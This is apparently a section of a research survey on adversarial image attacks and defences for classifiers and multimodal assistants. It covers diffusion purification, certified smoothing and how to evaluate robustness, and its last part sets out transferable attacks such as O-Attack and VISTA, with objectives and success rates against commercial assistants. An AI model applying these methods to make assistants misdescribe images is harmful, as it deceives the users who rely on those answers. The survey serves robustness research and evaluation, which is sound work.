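Purification has an advantage over adversarial training when the attack differs from the one used in training. Li and colleagues compared DiffPure with classifiers adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel value. Under ℓ₁ attacks, which can concentrate the change in a few values, DiffPure kept 44.3% accuracy, while the classifier that scored best against per-pixel attacks kept 8.48%. Under ℓ₂ attacks, the figures were 60.8% and 28.98%. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the trained classifiers and PGD with averaged gradients on DiffPure, which they consider the strongest attack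 on each kind of defence.

ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. It trains the model to recover the clean original from an attacked image with noise added, whereas an ordinary diffusion model would treat the perturbation as part of the picture. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, a modest gain, and these results come from the paper that introduced the method.

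Other attempts at improvement reduced accuracy under stronger attacks. GDMP, for example, steers the cleaned image toward the input to preserve the object. Lee and Kim found that its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under an attack with more useful gradients, compared with 38.44% for the same method without steering. Steering probably reduces accuracy because the input contains the perturbation, so staying close to it preserves some of the attack.

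Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier did not help either. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy under PGD by itself, 58.24% with purification that used 100 noise steps, and 52.97% with 200 steps. The classifier had learned to resist small changes to ordinary images, but not the much larger changes that a diffusion model makes.

In Lee and Kim's ImageNet test, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier had 38.71% robust accuracy at 4/255, about the same as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (39.11%), and was nearly eight points more accurate on clean images. But the test's PGD attack ran for only 20 steps. DiffAttack reduced a similar system's robust accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%. Both purification systems scored far below the 71.0% that the largest AdvXL model reached at this budget, though that model is much larger and was trained on far more images.

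### Randomness and compression

Diffusion purification can leave an image further from the clean original than the attack did. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the average Euclidean distance from the clean image on CIFAR-10 was 1.08 after a PGD attack and 3.64 after purification. The purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise reports that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations into consistent directions and rarely reverse them.

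If purification does not return the attacked image to the original, something else must explain the remaining robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes this robustness to randomness. It describes a test in which the attacker knows the random numbers the purifier will draw. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the attack direction and do little to remove perturbations. Liu and Wei cite a robust accuracy of 16.8% from that test.

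Liu and Wei tested DiffPure with and without giving the attacker its random numbers. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the numbers and 23.7% when they were fixed and given to the attacker. On ImageNet at 4/255, the same change reduced accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

These drops overstate how much randomness contributes. Averaging gradients had already reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.3% in their own test, and Lee and Kim's version of that attack reduced it to less than 47%. The ImageNet figures come from BPDA, which works poorly on diffusion models. DiffAttack reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet to 28.13% without access to the random numbers.

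Giving the attacker the random numbers also goes beyond the usual threat model, which allows a defender to draw fresh ones for each image. Liu and Wei regard the protection that randomness provides as gradient masking, citing a correlation of only 0.17 between averaged gradients and the best attack for a particular draw. But an attacker who can't predict the draw needs a perturbation that works for many draws, and such perturbations may be rarer. Randomness could then offer some real protection, at least against an attacker with a single try. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time and needs the defense to fail only once.

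Liu and Wei attribute the robustness that remains under fixed random numbers to compression. For a given draw, the cleaner f moves the clean image x to a new position f(x), and it moves slightly altered versions of x to positions close to f(x). They measure this with the ratio

CR = ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖ / ‖δ‖

for random small changes δ. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.231, so the classifier received random changes at less than a quarter of their original size. The ratio predicted robustness across different samplers:

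| Sampler | Average compression ratio | Accuracy with known random numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse steps only, no added noise at the start | 0.195 | 34.9 |
| DDPM, noise at every step | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| DDIM, deterministic reverse steps | 0.281 | 10.9 |

A purifier that shrinks perturbations acts like a reduction of the attacker's budget, so accuracy depends on how large a perturbation the classifier behind it can withstand. However, diffusion models shrink some changes more than others. They strongly compress changes that make an image look unnatural, but largely preserve changes between natural-looking images. An attacker who knows this has a reason to look for perturbations that keep the image looking natural.

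A 2025 attack called DiffBreak uses smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel. According to *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced two standard forms of diffusion purification to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because the attacker was free to make larger changes, this result doesn't replace the 45% at 8/255, but it weakens the claim that purification protects against every kind of attack. *TARO* also proposes an alternative purifier and reports that it held up substantially better against DiffBreak.

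### A guarantee from noisy votes

Unlike diffusion purification, denoised smoothing gives a guarantee that better attacks cannot overturn. It builds on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Most classifiers do poorly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a ready-made diffusion model and classifier.

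The diffusion model has to know how noisy its input is. Randomized smoothing produces x + σz, whereas the model expects √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α makes the two agree if ασ² = 1 − α, which gives

α = 1 / (1 + σ²)

The defender then picks the time t at which the schedule reaches this α. Papers state σ for pixel values from 0 to 1, but diffusion models usually use values from −1 to 1, which is twice the range, so the defender must first double σ. For σ = 0.5 this gives α = 0.5, which means much more noise than DiffPure adds. The model removes the noise in a single step, which limits the compute needed for each copy.

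Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. An attacker who shifts the image by a distance r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case this lowers the probability to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so no shift shorter than

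R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. R is the certified radius. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the shift, so it also covers an attacker who knows every detail of the defence.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 moves it by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, and changing them by 8/255 moves it by about 12.2. Both distances exceed the certified radius. A shift of 0.64 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 0.4/255.

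A more decisive vote gives a larger radius, but the defender can only estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.75. If all 10,000 copies agree, p is at least 0.9993 and R is 1.6, which just covers a change of 1/255 at every pixel. Reaching 12.2 at this noise level would require Φ⁻¹(p) to be above 24, which the defender could not establish with any feasible number of copies. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides the object and lowers p.

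Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported 71% at a distance of 0.5, 54% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. These figures are lower limits on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still resist every attack. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks, such as DiffPure's 45%, is an upper limit, because a stronger attack may reduce it.

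Denoised smoothing requires a lot of computation. Certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes 10,000 passes through the diffusion model and as many through the classifier. If each copy took ten milliseconds, an image would take 100 seconds. A defender who needs only a label can use fewer copies, but even 100 would be too slow for most live video. Li and colleagues consider the amount of computation a serious obstacle to practical use.

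The method needs only a label for each copy, so it can also smooth zero-shot CLIP. Votes are harder to count when a multimodal assistant answers in free text.

### Cleaning CLIP's vectors and counter-perturbations

A cheaper idea for CLIP is to clean the image vector, which has hundreds of entries in place of some 150,000 pixel values. In a simple version, the defender moves the vector u(x) part of the way towards a fixed reference r, such as the vector of a caption that names no object. If a and b are again the vectors of the right and the wrong caption and G(x) is the gap between their scores, the gap after a move by a fraction λ is

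(1 − λ) G(x) + λ r · (a − b)

The second term does not depend on the image, so this kind of cleaning shifts the threshold at which CLIP's answer changes but does not distinguish attacked images from clean ones. An attacker who knows λ and r only has to push G(x) past the new threshold.

A cleaner trained on the vectors of many ordinary images could do more, because its correction would depend on the image, but it would still have to detect that an attacked vector is unusual. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already made targeted perturbations against models with a shared embedding space, and a detector ranked the resulting vectors well inside the normal range.

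Another defense adds a counter-perturbation to the received image. The defender runs the label-free attack on the image to find a small change that moves its vector as far as possible, then classifies the result. This is intended to push the image back out of the region where the attacker put it. The method needs no training, but it takes several gradient steps per image and can disturb clean images. An adaptive attacker would treat the defender's search as part of the model and compute gradients through it, as attackers now do with diffusion purifiers.

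Lee and Kim's tests of two other test-time defences on CIFAR-10 classifiers show how much the attacker's gradient method can change measured accuracy. DISCO, which predicts clean colour values from the surrounding pixels, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA but 0.00% when the attack used gradients through the whole defence. SODEF adds a component meant to pull altered inputs back to stable points. It seemed to raise its classifier's accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attacker used the adjoint method, but with direct gradients accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

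## Measuring robustness when the output is free text

Robust accuracy is simple to compute for a classifier because each image has one correct label. A multimodal assistant can correctly describe a photograph of a dog on a beach in thousands of ways. It can also name the dog but get the beach wrong, and its answer may change when the user rephrases or repeats the question. Anyone testing such a model first has to decide which answers count as failures, and researchers have done this in different ways.

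### From caption scores to keywords

For image descriptions, a common score is CIDEr, which compares the assistant's caption c with captions r₁ … rₘ that people wrote for the same image:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ cos( gₙ(c), gₙ(rⱼ) )

Here gₙ(c) lists how often each phrase of n words occurs in the caption, with more weight on phrases rare in the dataset. The final score averages over phrase lengths from one to four words. It is not a percentage, and after the usual scaling LLaVA scores about 120 on clean images from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

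CIDEr measures how much wording a caption shares with reference captions, so a correct caption in unusual words scores low, while a caption with one crucial wrong noun can still score fairly well. A score near zero also doesn't distinguish between an assistant that produced gibberish, one that refused to answer and one that fluently described a different scene.

For questions about an image, the usual accuracy measure gives a model's answer full credit if at least three of ten people gave the same answer, and partial credit if one or two did. Exact match is stricter. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested six commercial assistants on clean images and measured an average accuracy of 60.7% with partial credit and 50.3% with exact match. Both measures can reject a correct answer such as "a city bus" because people wrote "bus". Some summaries also mix units.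 Schlarmann and colleagues averaged two CIDEr scores and two accuracies for each model, which gives captioning more weight because CIDEr scores can exceed 100.

In a targeted attack, researchers can check whether the answer contains the exact string the attacker chose. This is the right test if the attacker wants the assistant to recommend a fraudulent web address, since one wrong character breaks the link. If the attacker wants the assistant to describe a street as a harbour, the test would miss almost every success, because the same false description can be worded in many ways.

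Keyword matching accepts a wider range of answers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, assigned three keywords to each target and had a language model decide which of them an answer mentioned or implied. When they removed the part of their attack that searches for vulnerable image regions, the share of one commercial assistant's answers that matched at least two keywords rose from 29% to 55%, but the success rate according to a language-model judge fell from 85% to 83%. The search therefore seemed to weaken the attack when measured by keywords, but to help slightly when measured by the judge.

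Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a text encoder produces for the answer and a reference. It tolerates rewording, but sentences that differ only in a number or a "not" often have similar vectors. Different encoders also produce different ranges of similarity, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

### The judge's threshold

Many recent papers on targeted attacks use a language model as a judge. The assistant describes both the attacked image and a target image, whose content the attacker wants it to report. The judge then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. If sᵢ is the score for image i out of N, the attack success rate at threshold τ is

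ASR(τ) = (100/N) · (number of images with sᵢ > τ)

Nie, Zhang and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore differences in phrasing and minor details. A score from 0.3 to 0.5 means the descriptions share only a general theme. A score from 0.5 to 0.7 means they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and a score of 0.7 or higher means they agree on the core meaning.

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Two attacks each perturb 100 images. With attack A, 20 answers score 0.1, 42 score 0.4, 26 score 0.6 and 12 score 0.8. With attack B, 55 answers score 0.1 and 45 score 0.8.

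| Attack | Success at 0.3 (%) | Success at 0.5 (%) | Success at 0.7 (%) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 38 | 12 | 0.44 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0.42 |

Attack A looks far stronger at a threshold of 0.3 and far weaker at 0.7, although the answers are the same. The mean score shows almost none of this difference.

Real results can vary just as much with the threshold. One attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded 97% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 69% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.7 on one commercial assistant, and 70%, 31% and 11% on another. They use 0.3 for their main results, while Nie, Zhang and colleagues use 0.5 for theirs. Even papers with the same threshold can apply it differently. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) counts a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues do not. The difference could matter if the judge often gives round numbers.

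A threshold of 0.3 doesn't seem to count many chance matches as successes. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison, several older attacks succeeded on at most 4% of images at this threshold, so descriptions of unrelated pictures rarely reach it. The low threshold mainly adds partial successes. For example, Nie, Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water. Several assistants reported geese or ducks next to a colourful dock, and one called the picture a "surreal, composite image". A judge may give such an answer a high score even though it warns the user that something is wrong.

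A single similarity score also can't distinguish an attack that only ruins the answer from one that makes the assistant report what the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores disruption of the answer separately from injection of the attacker's target.

### How well judges agree with people

Judges can be very accurate when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge agreed with people who had not seen its verdicts on 99.0% of 300 answers. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the people accepted.

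Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three annotators whether each of 300 answers matched the attacker's target. At a threshold of 0.3, the judge agreed with the majority on 93.7% of the answers. But raw agreement means little when nearly every attack succeeds. For one assistant, the annotators counted 92 of 100 attacks as successful. The judge agreed with them on 95 of the 100, while a judge that called every attack a success would have agreed on 92.

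Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side labels an answer a success. Kappa was 0.81 for all 300 answers but only 0.64 for that assistant. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the lower value to the high success rate and point to an adjusted kappa of 0.90. The adjusted version assumes 50% chance agreement whatever the success rate, so it doesn't solve the problem that the sample's eight failures are too few to show how reliably the judge recognizes one.

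Agreement is weaker on graded ratings. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) compares a language model's ratings of 20 dataset entries with the averaged ratings of two graduate students. The model's ratings matched the students' average exactly on 35% to 70% of entries, depending on the criterion, and were within one point on 85% to 100%. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests caution about thresholds, because a small shift in a judge's scores can move many answers across them.

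*Beyond Random Starts* used two judges to rate the same answers to the same attacked images. A better starting point for the attack raised the mean score equally under both judges, but its effect on the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 depended on the judge, because the more lenient one already counted most answers as successes.

Some validation studies use a second language model instead of people. The "human" labeller in *VisInject* is Claude Opus 4.7. It rated 110 pairs of answers, and the judge rated the attack's influence one level lower than Claude did on about 30% of them. Comparing two models can reveal inconsistency, but their agreement wouldn't show that people would agree, because models can share the same errors.

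### Attacking a whole answer

A measured score also depends on how well the attacker searched. For a classifier, the attacker raises the loss on one label. For an assistant, the usual loss covers a whole reference answer y with T tokens:

L(x, p, y) = −Σₜ log P( yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p )

Here x is the image, p the prompt and yₜ the t-th token. Each term is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the next token, given the image, the prompt and the correct preceding tokens. An untargeted attack maximizes the loss on a correct answer, and a targeted attack minimizes it on the attacker's chosen answer.

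Maximizing this loss lowers the probability of one particular sentence, but the assistant can still describe the image correctly in other words. For example, if an attack raises the loss by making "A dog runs on the beach" very improbable, the assistant may write "The puppy is running along the shore", which is also a correct caption.

Schlarmann and colleagues address this by attacking each image several times, with a different correct caption or answer as the reference each time. In effect, the image receives the worst score found:

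score(x) = minₖ S( answer to x + δₖ )

Here S is CIDEr or accuracy, and δₖ is the perturbation computed against reference k. The attacks start with 100 steps at low numerical precision. The attacker stops working on an image once its score falls below a set threshold, and runs a slower attack at higher precision on the rest. For question answering, Schlarmann and colleagues add targeted attacks.

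In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan compared an attack on a single reference with such an ensemble. They tested LLaVA with three image encoders at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using 500 images from each dataset. The caption scores below are averages over two datasets, and the accuracies over four.

| Encoder | Measure | Clean | One reference | Ensemble |
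|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | CIDEr | 100.34 | 5.06 | 1.09 |
| Original CLIP | accuracy (%) | 54.55 | 12.48 | 0.00 |
| FARE | CIDEr | 87.56 | 38.98 | 13.03 |
| FARE | accuracy (%) | 48.54 | 25.92 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | CIDEr | 85.63 | 30.26 | 11.18 |
| Sim-CLIP | accuracy (%) | 46.37 | 21.77 | 13.12 |

FARE seems to keep almost half of its clean caption score under the weaker attack, but it keeps about 15% under the ensemble. Some of this difference may come from the higher precision rather than the extra references.

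A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, FARE and Sim-CLIP had almost the same accuracy under the single-reference attack (22.92% and 22.96%). Under the ensemble attack, accuracy was 8.08% for FARE and 12.80% for Sim-CLIP.

In the single-reference results on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, LLaVA with the original CLIP had an accuracy of 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. This increase is a warning sign that the attack missed stronger perturbations, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The ensemble reduced accuracy to zero.

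Malik and colleagues also retested defences that change only the prompt, for example by telling the assistant that an image may have been manipulated. Earlier work had reported that these defences improved robustness under a single-reference attack, but against the ensemble they gave the undefended model only marginal gains.

Targeted attacks can require far more steps. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps per attempt and tested only 25 images with three target captions each. These 75 attempts are too few to measure small differences between defences.

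### One image, several prompts

An attacker who puts an altered image online usually can't choose what people will ask about it. Suppose an attack works on each of three prompts with probability 0.8, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that it works at least once is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

and the probability that it works every time is

0.8³ = 0.512

A paper could therefore report 99.2%, 80% or 51.2% for the same attack. The 99.2% figure is appropriate if the attacker needs to deceive only one user, and the 51.2% figure is appropriate if the attacker needs to deceive every user.

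Outcomes for the same image are probably not independent across prompts. If the perturbation makes the encoder represent a different scene, related prompts are likely to fail together. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested four ways of asking for a description, and on one assistant the success rates were 93%, 91%, 92% and 90%. The wording hardly changed the success rate, but different images may have succeeded each time, so the share that succeeded on all four prompts could be anywhere from 66% to 90%.

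All four prompts also set much the same task. A harder test is to optimize an image for one task and use it for another. Nie, Zhang and colleagues perturbed images to resemble a target scene, then asked ordinary questions about the original scene. Average accuracy across six assistants fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, so the damage extended well beyond descriptions. Assistants may still answer some questions correctly, such as whether it is daytime, because the answer is the same for the original and target scenes.

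Many assistants choose words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed in one answer and fail in another. An attack that works in 30% of answers to a given prompt will work at least once in ten independent answers with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Always choosing the most probable word makes test results repeatable, but they may not represent what users see.

### Clean errors, refusals and budgets

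The accuracies above also show why clean errors matter. The six assistants already lost 39.3 points without an attack. One can describe the effect of the attack as a fall of 44.6 points, a relative loss of 73%, or an error rate of 84%. The last figure blames the attack for mistakes that the assistants would have made anyway. A clearer measure considers only images that the assistant handled correctly before the attack:

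success rate = (right when clean and wrong when attacked) / (right when clean)

The targeted version needs a different control, in which the tester compares the assistant's description of the unaltered image with the target and counts how often the score already passes the threshold.

The way refusals are counted can raise or lower the measured success rate of an attack. Suppose an assistant gives the attacker's answer for 40 of 100 images, refuses to answer for 20 and is right for the other 40. The targeted success rate is 40%, or 50% if the tester leaves refusals out of the total. If any failure to give a right answer counts as a success for the attacker, the rate is 60%. A refusal leaves the user without an answer but does not give them a false one, so the tester should count refusals separately. The tester should also record how often the assistant refuses on clean images.

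Perturbation budgets differ widely between papers. Schlarmann and colleagues tested assistants at 2/255 and 4/255, and Malik and colleagues mainly used 4/255 and 8/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report their main results at 16/255, as do Nie, Zhang and colleagues, partly because transfer attacks need larger perturbations than white-box attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on one assistant succeeded on 26% of images at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 97% at 16/255. Success at 16/255 is therefore weak evidence that an attack works at smaller budgets.

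The perturbation budget is easier to interpret when it is compared with harmless edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes perturbations about as visible as the effect of cropping two pixels and resizing the image. If an ordinary crop of that size also changes the answer, the answer was unstable even without an attacker.

### Models that change after the test

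A company can update a closed model, its image processing or its default settings without notice. Nie, Zhang and colleagues warn that model identifiers and a fixed prompt don't ensure identical results, and that results for one version don't apply to others in the same family. In one of their tests, raising the model's reasoning effort from none to high increased the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

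Two published results show how hard it is to compare such tests. Both are for M-Attack, an earlier transfer attack, against Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured a success rate of 9.0% with a threshold of 0.3, while Nie, Zhang and colleagues measured 42.8% with a stricter threshold of 0.5, which should have lowered the rate. The groups used different numbers of images and may have used different judges and surrogate models, and the service may have changed between the tests. Without the original images and answers, an outsider can't tell which of these differences explains the gap.

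### A reporting standard

A report on the robustness of an assistant should include the following:

- the attacker's goal, with separate counts for the attacker's answer, other wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals
- results on the same images without an attack and after harmless edits
- results at several budgets, including small ones such as 4/255
- for a defence, a white-box attack with several references that takes the defence into account and reduces the undefended model's score almost to zero
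- the prompts and the number of answers sampled for each, with success rates for the average prompt, for at least one prompt and for all prompts
- the judge's version and instructions, the distribution of its scores, and a comparison with people that includes enough failures and borderline cases
- the number of images and a confidence interval
- the test date, model version and settings, along with the attacked images and raw answers, so that others can score them again.

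Evaluations from 2026 meet different parts of this standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy come closest to meeting its requirements for the judge and for statistics, using four thresholds, a human check and confidence intervals. The intervals are wide because they tested each assistant on only 100 images. For example, a measured 81% has an interval of 72.2% to 87.5%. Their human check covers only the lowest threshold, and all their prompts ask for descriptions.

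Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested more images and different tasks, published the judge's full instructions, and varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for two attacks. They list most of what others would need to repeat the work, including random seeds and raw answers, but do not report comparing their judge with people.

Malik and colleagues used the strongest attacks of the three groups and reported clean scores throughout. They scored captioning with CIDEr and question answering with accuracy, which don't require a judge but can't distinguish a refusal from a false description. Their protocol is the best of the three for testing a defence, while the other two measure what an outsider can do to a closed service.

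## Attacks that transfer to commercial multimodal assistants

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for them. An attacker can still compute a perturbation using open image encoders and upload the perturbed image. In tests from 2026, such images often made commercial assistants describe a picture of the attacker's choosing instead of the original. Most of these tests used a fairly large perturbation budget of 16/255.

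### Aiming at another picture

The attacker starts with a source image x, which the assistant will receive, and a target image t, which shows what the assistant should report. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source is a butterfly and the target is a person asleep in bed with cats. The attacker alters the butterfly picture until several open encoders give it nearly the same vectors as the bedroom scene. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the general aim as

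minimize Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t) )  subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here fₘ is the m-th open encoder, and Dₘ measures the distance between its outputs for the two images, for example as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim model during this search. When Nie and colleagues uploaded the altered butterfly image, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than a dozen other assistants described it as showing someone in bed with cats.

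Attacks that use a target image work better against assistants than against encoders that match images with text. Zhang and colleagues report that perturbing an image to resemble another image works poorly when the task is to match it with a caption. But an assistant's language model has learned to interpret image vectors, so it probably produces a similar description when the perturbed image's vector is close to the target's.

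### From AttackVLM to FOA-Attack

AttackVLM (2023) was an early attack that used the open image-text models CLIP and BLIP as surrogates. Later that year, an attack on Google's Bard assistant searched for weaknesses common to several surrogates while varying the image's frequency content. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reran both attacks on more recent assistants (GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), neither succeeded on more than 7% of images. Giving AttackVLM about 800 queries to the victim model for each image did not help.

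AnyAttack and M-Attack both appeared in 2025. AnyAttack trains a network on a large collection of unlabeled images to generate the perturbation. M-Attack compares random crops of the attacked image with the target at each step, which probably spreads the target's content over the whole picture. The M-Attack paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

FOA-Attack, an earlier method from Jia and colleagues' group, also compares parts of the two images. It groups the vectors of similar patches into clusters and matches the attacked image's cluster centres aᵢ with the target's cluster centres bⱼ by minimizing

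Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ [ 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) ]

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that the matching assigns to the pair. This is an optimal transport problem, in which every cluster has to be fully matched. A cluster of sky must therefore find a partner even if the target has no sky, and the resulting gradient can mislead the search. The group's newer method, IAU-FOA, loosens this requirement for poorly matched clusters. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the search.

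### Why the perturbations transfer

Two encoders can use different coordinates and still arrange images in the same way. Suppose the victim's vector for every image is a rotated version of the surrogate's, so that v(x) = R · s(x) for some rotation R. Rotations preserve distances, which gives

‖ v(x + δ) − v(t) ‖ = ‖ s(x + δ) − s(t) ‖

An attacker who brings the image close to the target in the surrogate then does the same in the victim, without knowing R.

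Real encoders match only approximately. Nie and colleagues measured how closely, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Each row of X is one layer's vector for an image, and the same row of Y is another layer's vector for that image, both after subtracting the average vector. The norm is the square root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the images identically up to rotation and scale.

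O-Attack is based on a comparison of the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the image encoders in two open assistants, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, on 1,000 captioned photographs. The highest similarity between surrogate and victim was not in the final layers, although most earlier attacks had used only those. O-Attack therefore aligns the attacked image with the target over the last 15 layers of the largest CLIP surrogate and the last four of two smaller ones.

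This measurement alone is weak evidence for transfer to closed models, because both victim models were open. Also, encoders that arrange ordinary photographs similarly may still respond differently to a perturbation, and Nie and colleagues concede that CKA does not settle this. In a more direct test on six closed commercial assistants, the extra layers raised the average success rate of a partial version of O-Attack from 60.7% to 71.2%.

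O-Attack also favours perturbations on which the surrogates agree. For each surrogate and each random crop, it computes a score r for the similarity between the attacked image and the target, then maximizes

mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

A similar term draws the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source. If the victim behaves like a reweighted mixture of the surrogates and crops, its expected score is at least

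μ − √κ · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r, and κ measures how far the weights differ from the attacker's. With made-up values of μ = 0.6 and κ = 1, the lower limit is 0.5 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.3 when σ is 0.3. A perturbation that works moderately well on every surrogate can therefore be a safer choice than one that works very well on some and badly on others. The bound is no guarantee against a particular assistant, because a closed model may not resemble any such mixture.

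O-Attack randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search to create more variety. Without this step, average success on the six assistants fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Average success also rose with the number of surrogates, from 60.0% with one to between 70% and 75% with two and 82.2% with four.

### Success rates in September 2026

Nie and colleagues published the broadest comparison in September 2026. They paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 target photographs from COCO, used a perturbation budget of 16/255, and asked each assistant to describe the attacked image and the target. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, both from 2026, used additional surrogates.

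| Assistant | M-Attack (%) | FOA-Attack (%) | M-Attack-V2 (%) | MPCAttack (%) | O-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Average of ten assistants | 36.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

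O-Attack did best on all ten assistants. Nie and colleagues call these frontier models, a generous label for some, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is a small, inexpensive version. On 14 other models, O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.7%. The most resistant was ByteDance's Seed 2.0, at 49.2%.

The assistants' answers often still included parts of the source image, as with the toy fire engine. After Nie and colleagues perturbed a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, several assistants reported sheep inside a red vehicle with a Yamaha logo. Attacks can also make a model describe a scene that matches neither the source nor the target, as when one model described a busy street although the target was a marina.

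### Using answers to guide the attack

VISTA, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in October 2026, first finds which parts of the source image most affect an assistant's answers. It covers 40 regions with grey squares, one at a time, and questions the assistant about each result in three ways. It requests a neutral description, tests whether the assistant sees the target, and encourages the assistant to see it. VISTA then computes the perturbation on eight open encoders, allowing larger changes in the regions that affected the answers most.

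One version asks these questions of Qwen3-VL, an open assistant running on the attacker's own computer, and never queries the victim. The other asks the victim directly, which takes 121 queries and costs 15 to 21 US cents per image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 image pairs with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and the prompt "Describe this image.", and counted a similarity of 0.3 as a success.

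| Attack | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA, no queries to the victim | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA, 121 queries to the victim | 97 | 85 | 70 |

VISTA clearly outperforms the older attacks only on Claude, and the probing seems to explain most of that lead. Without probing, the success rate of the version that queries the victim fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. At the stricter threshold of 0.5 that Nie and colleagues use, this version's success rates are much lower even with probing, for example 31% on Claude.

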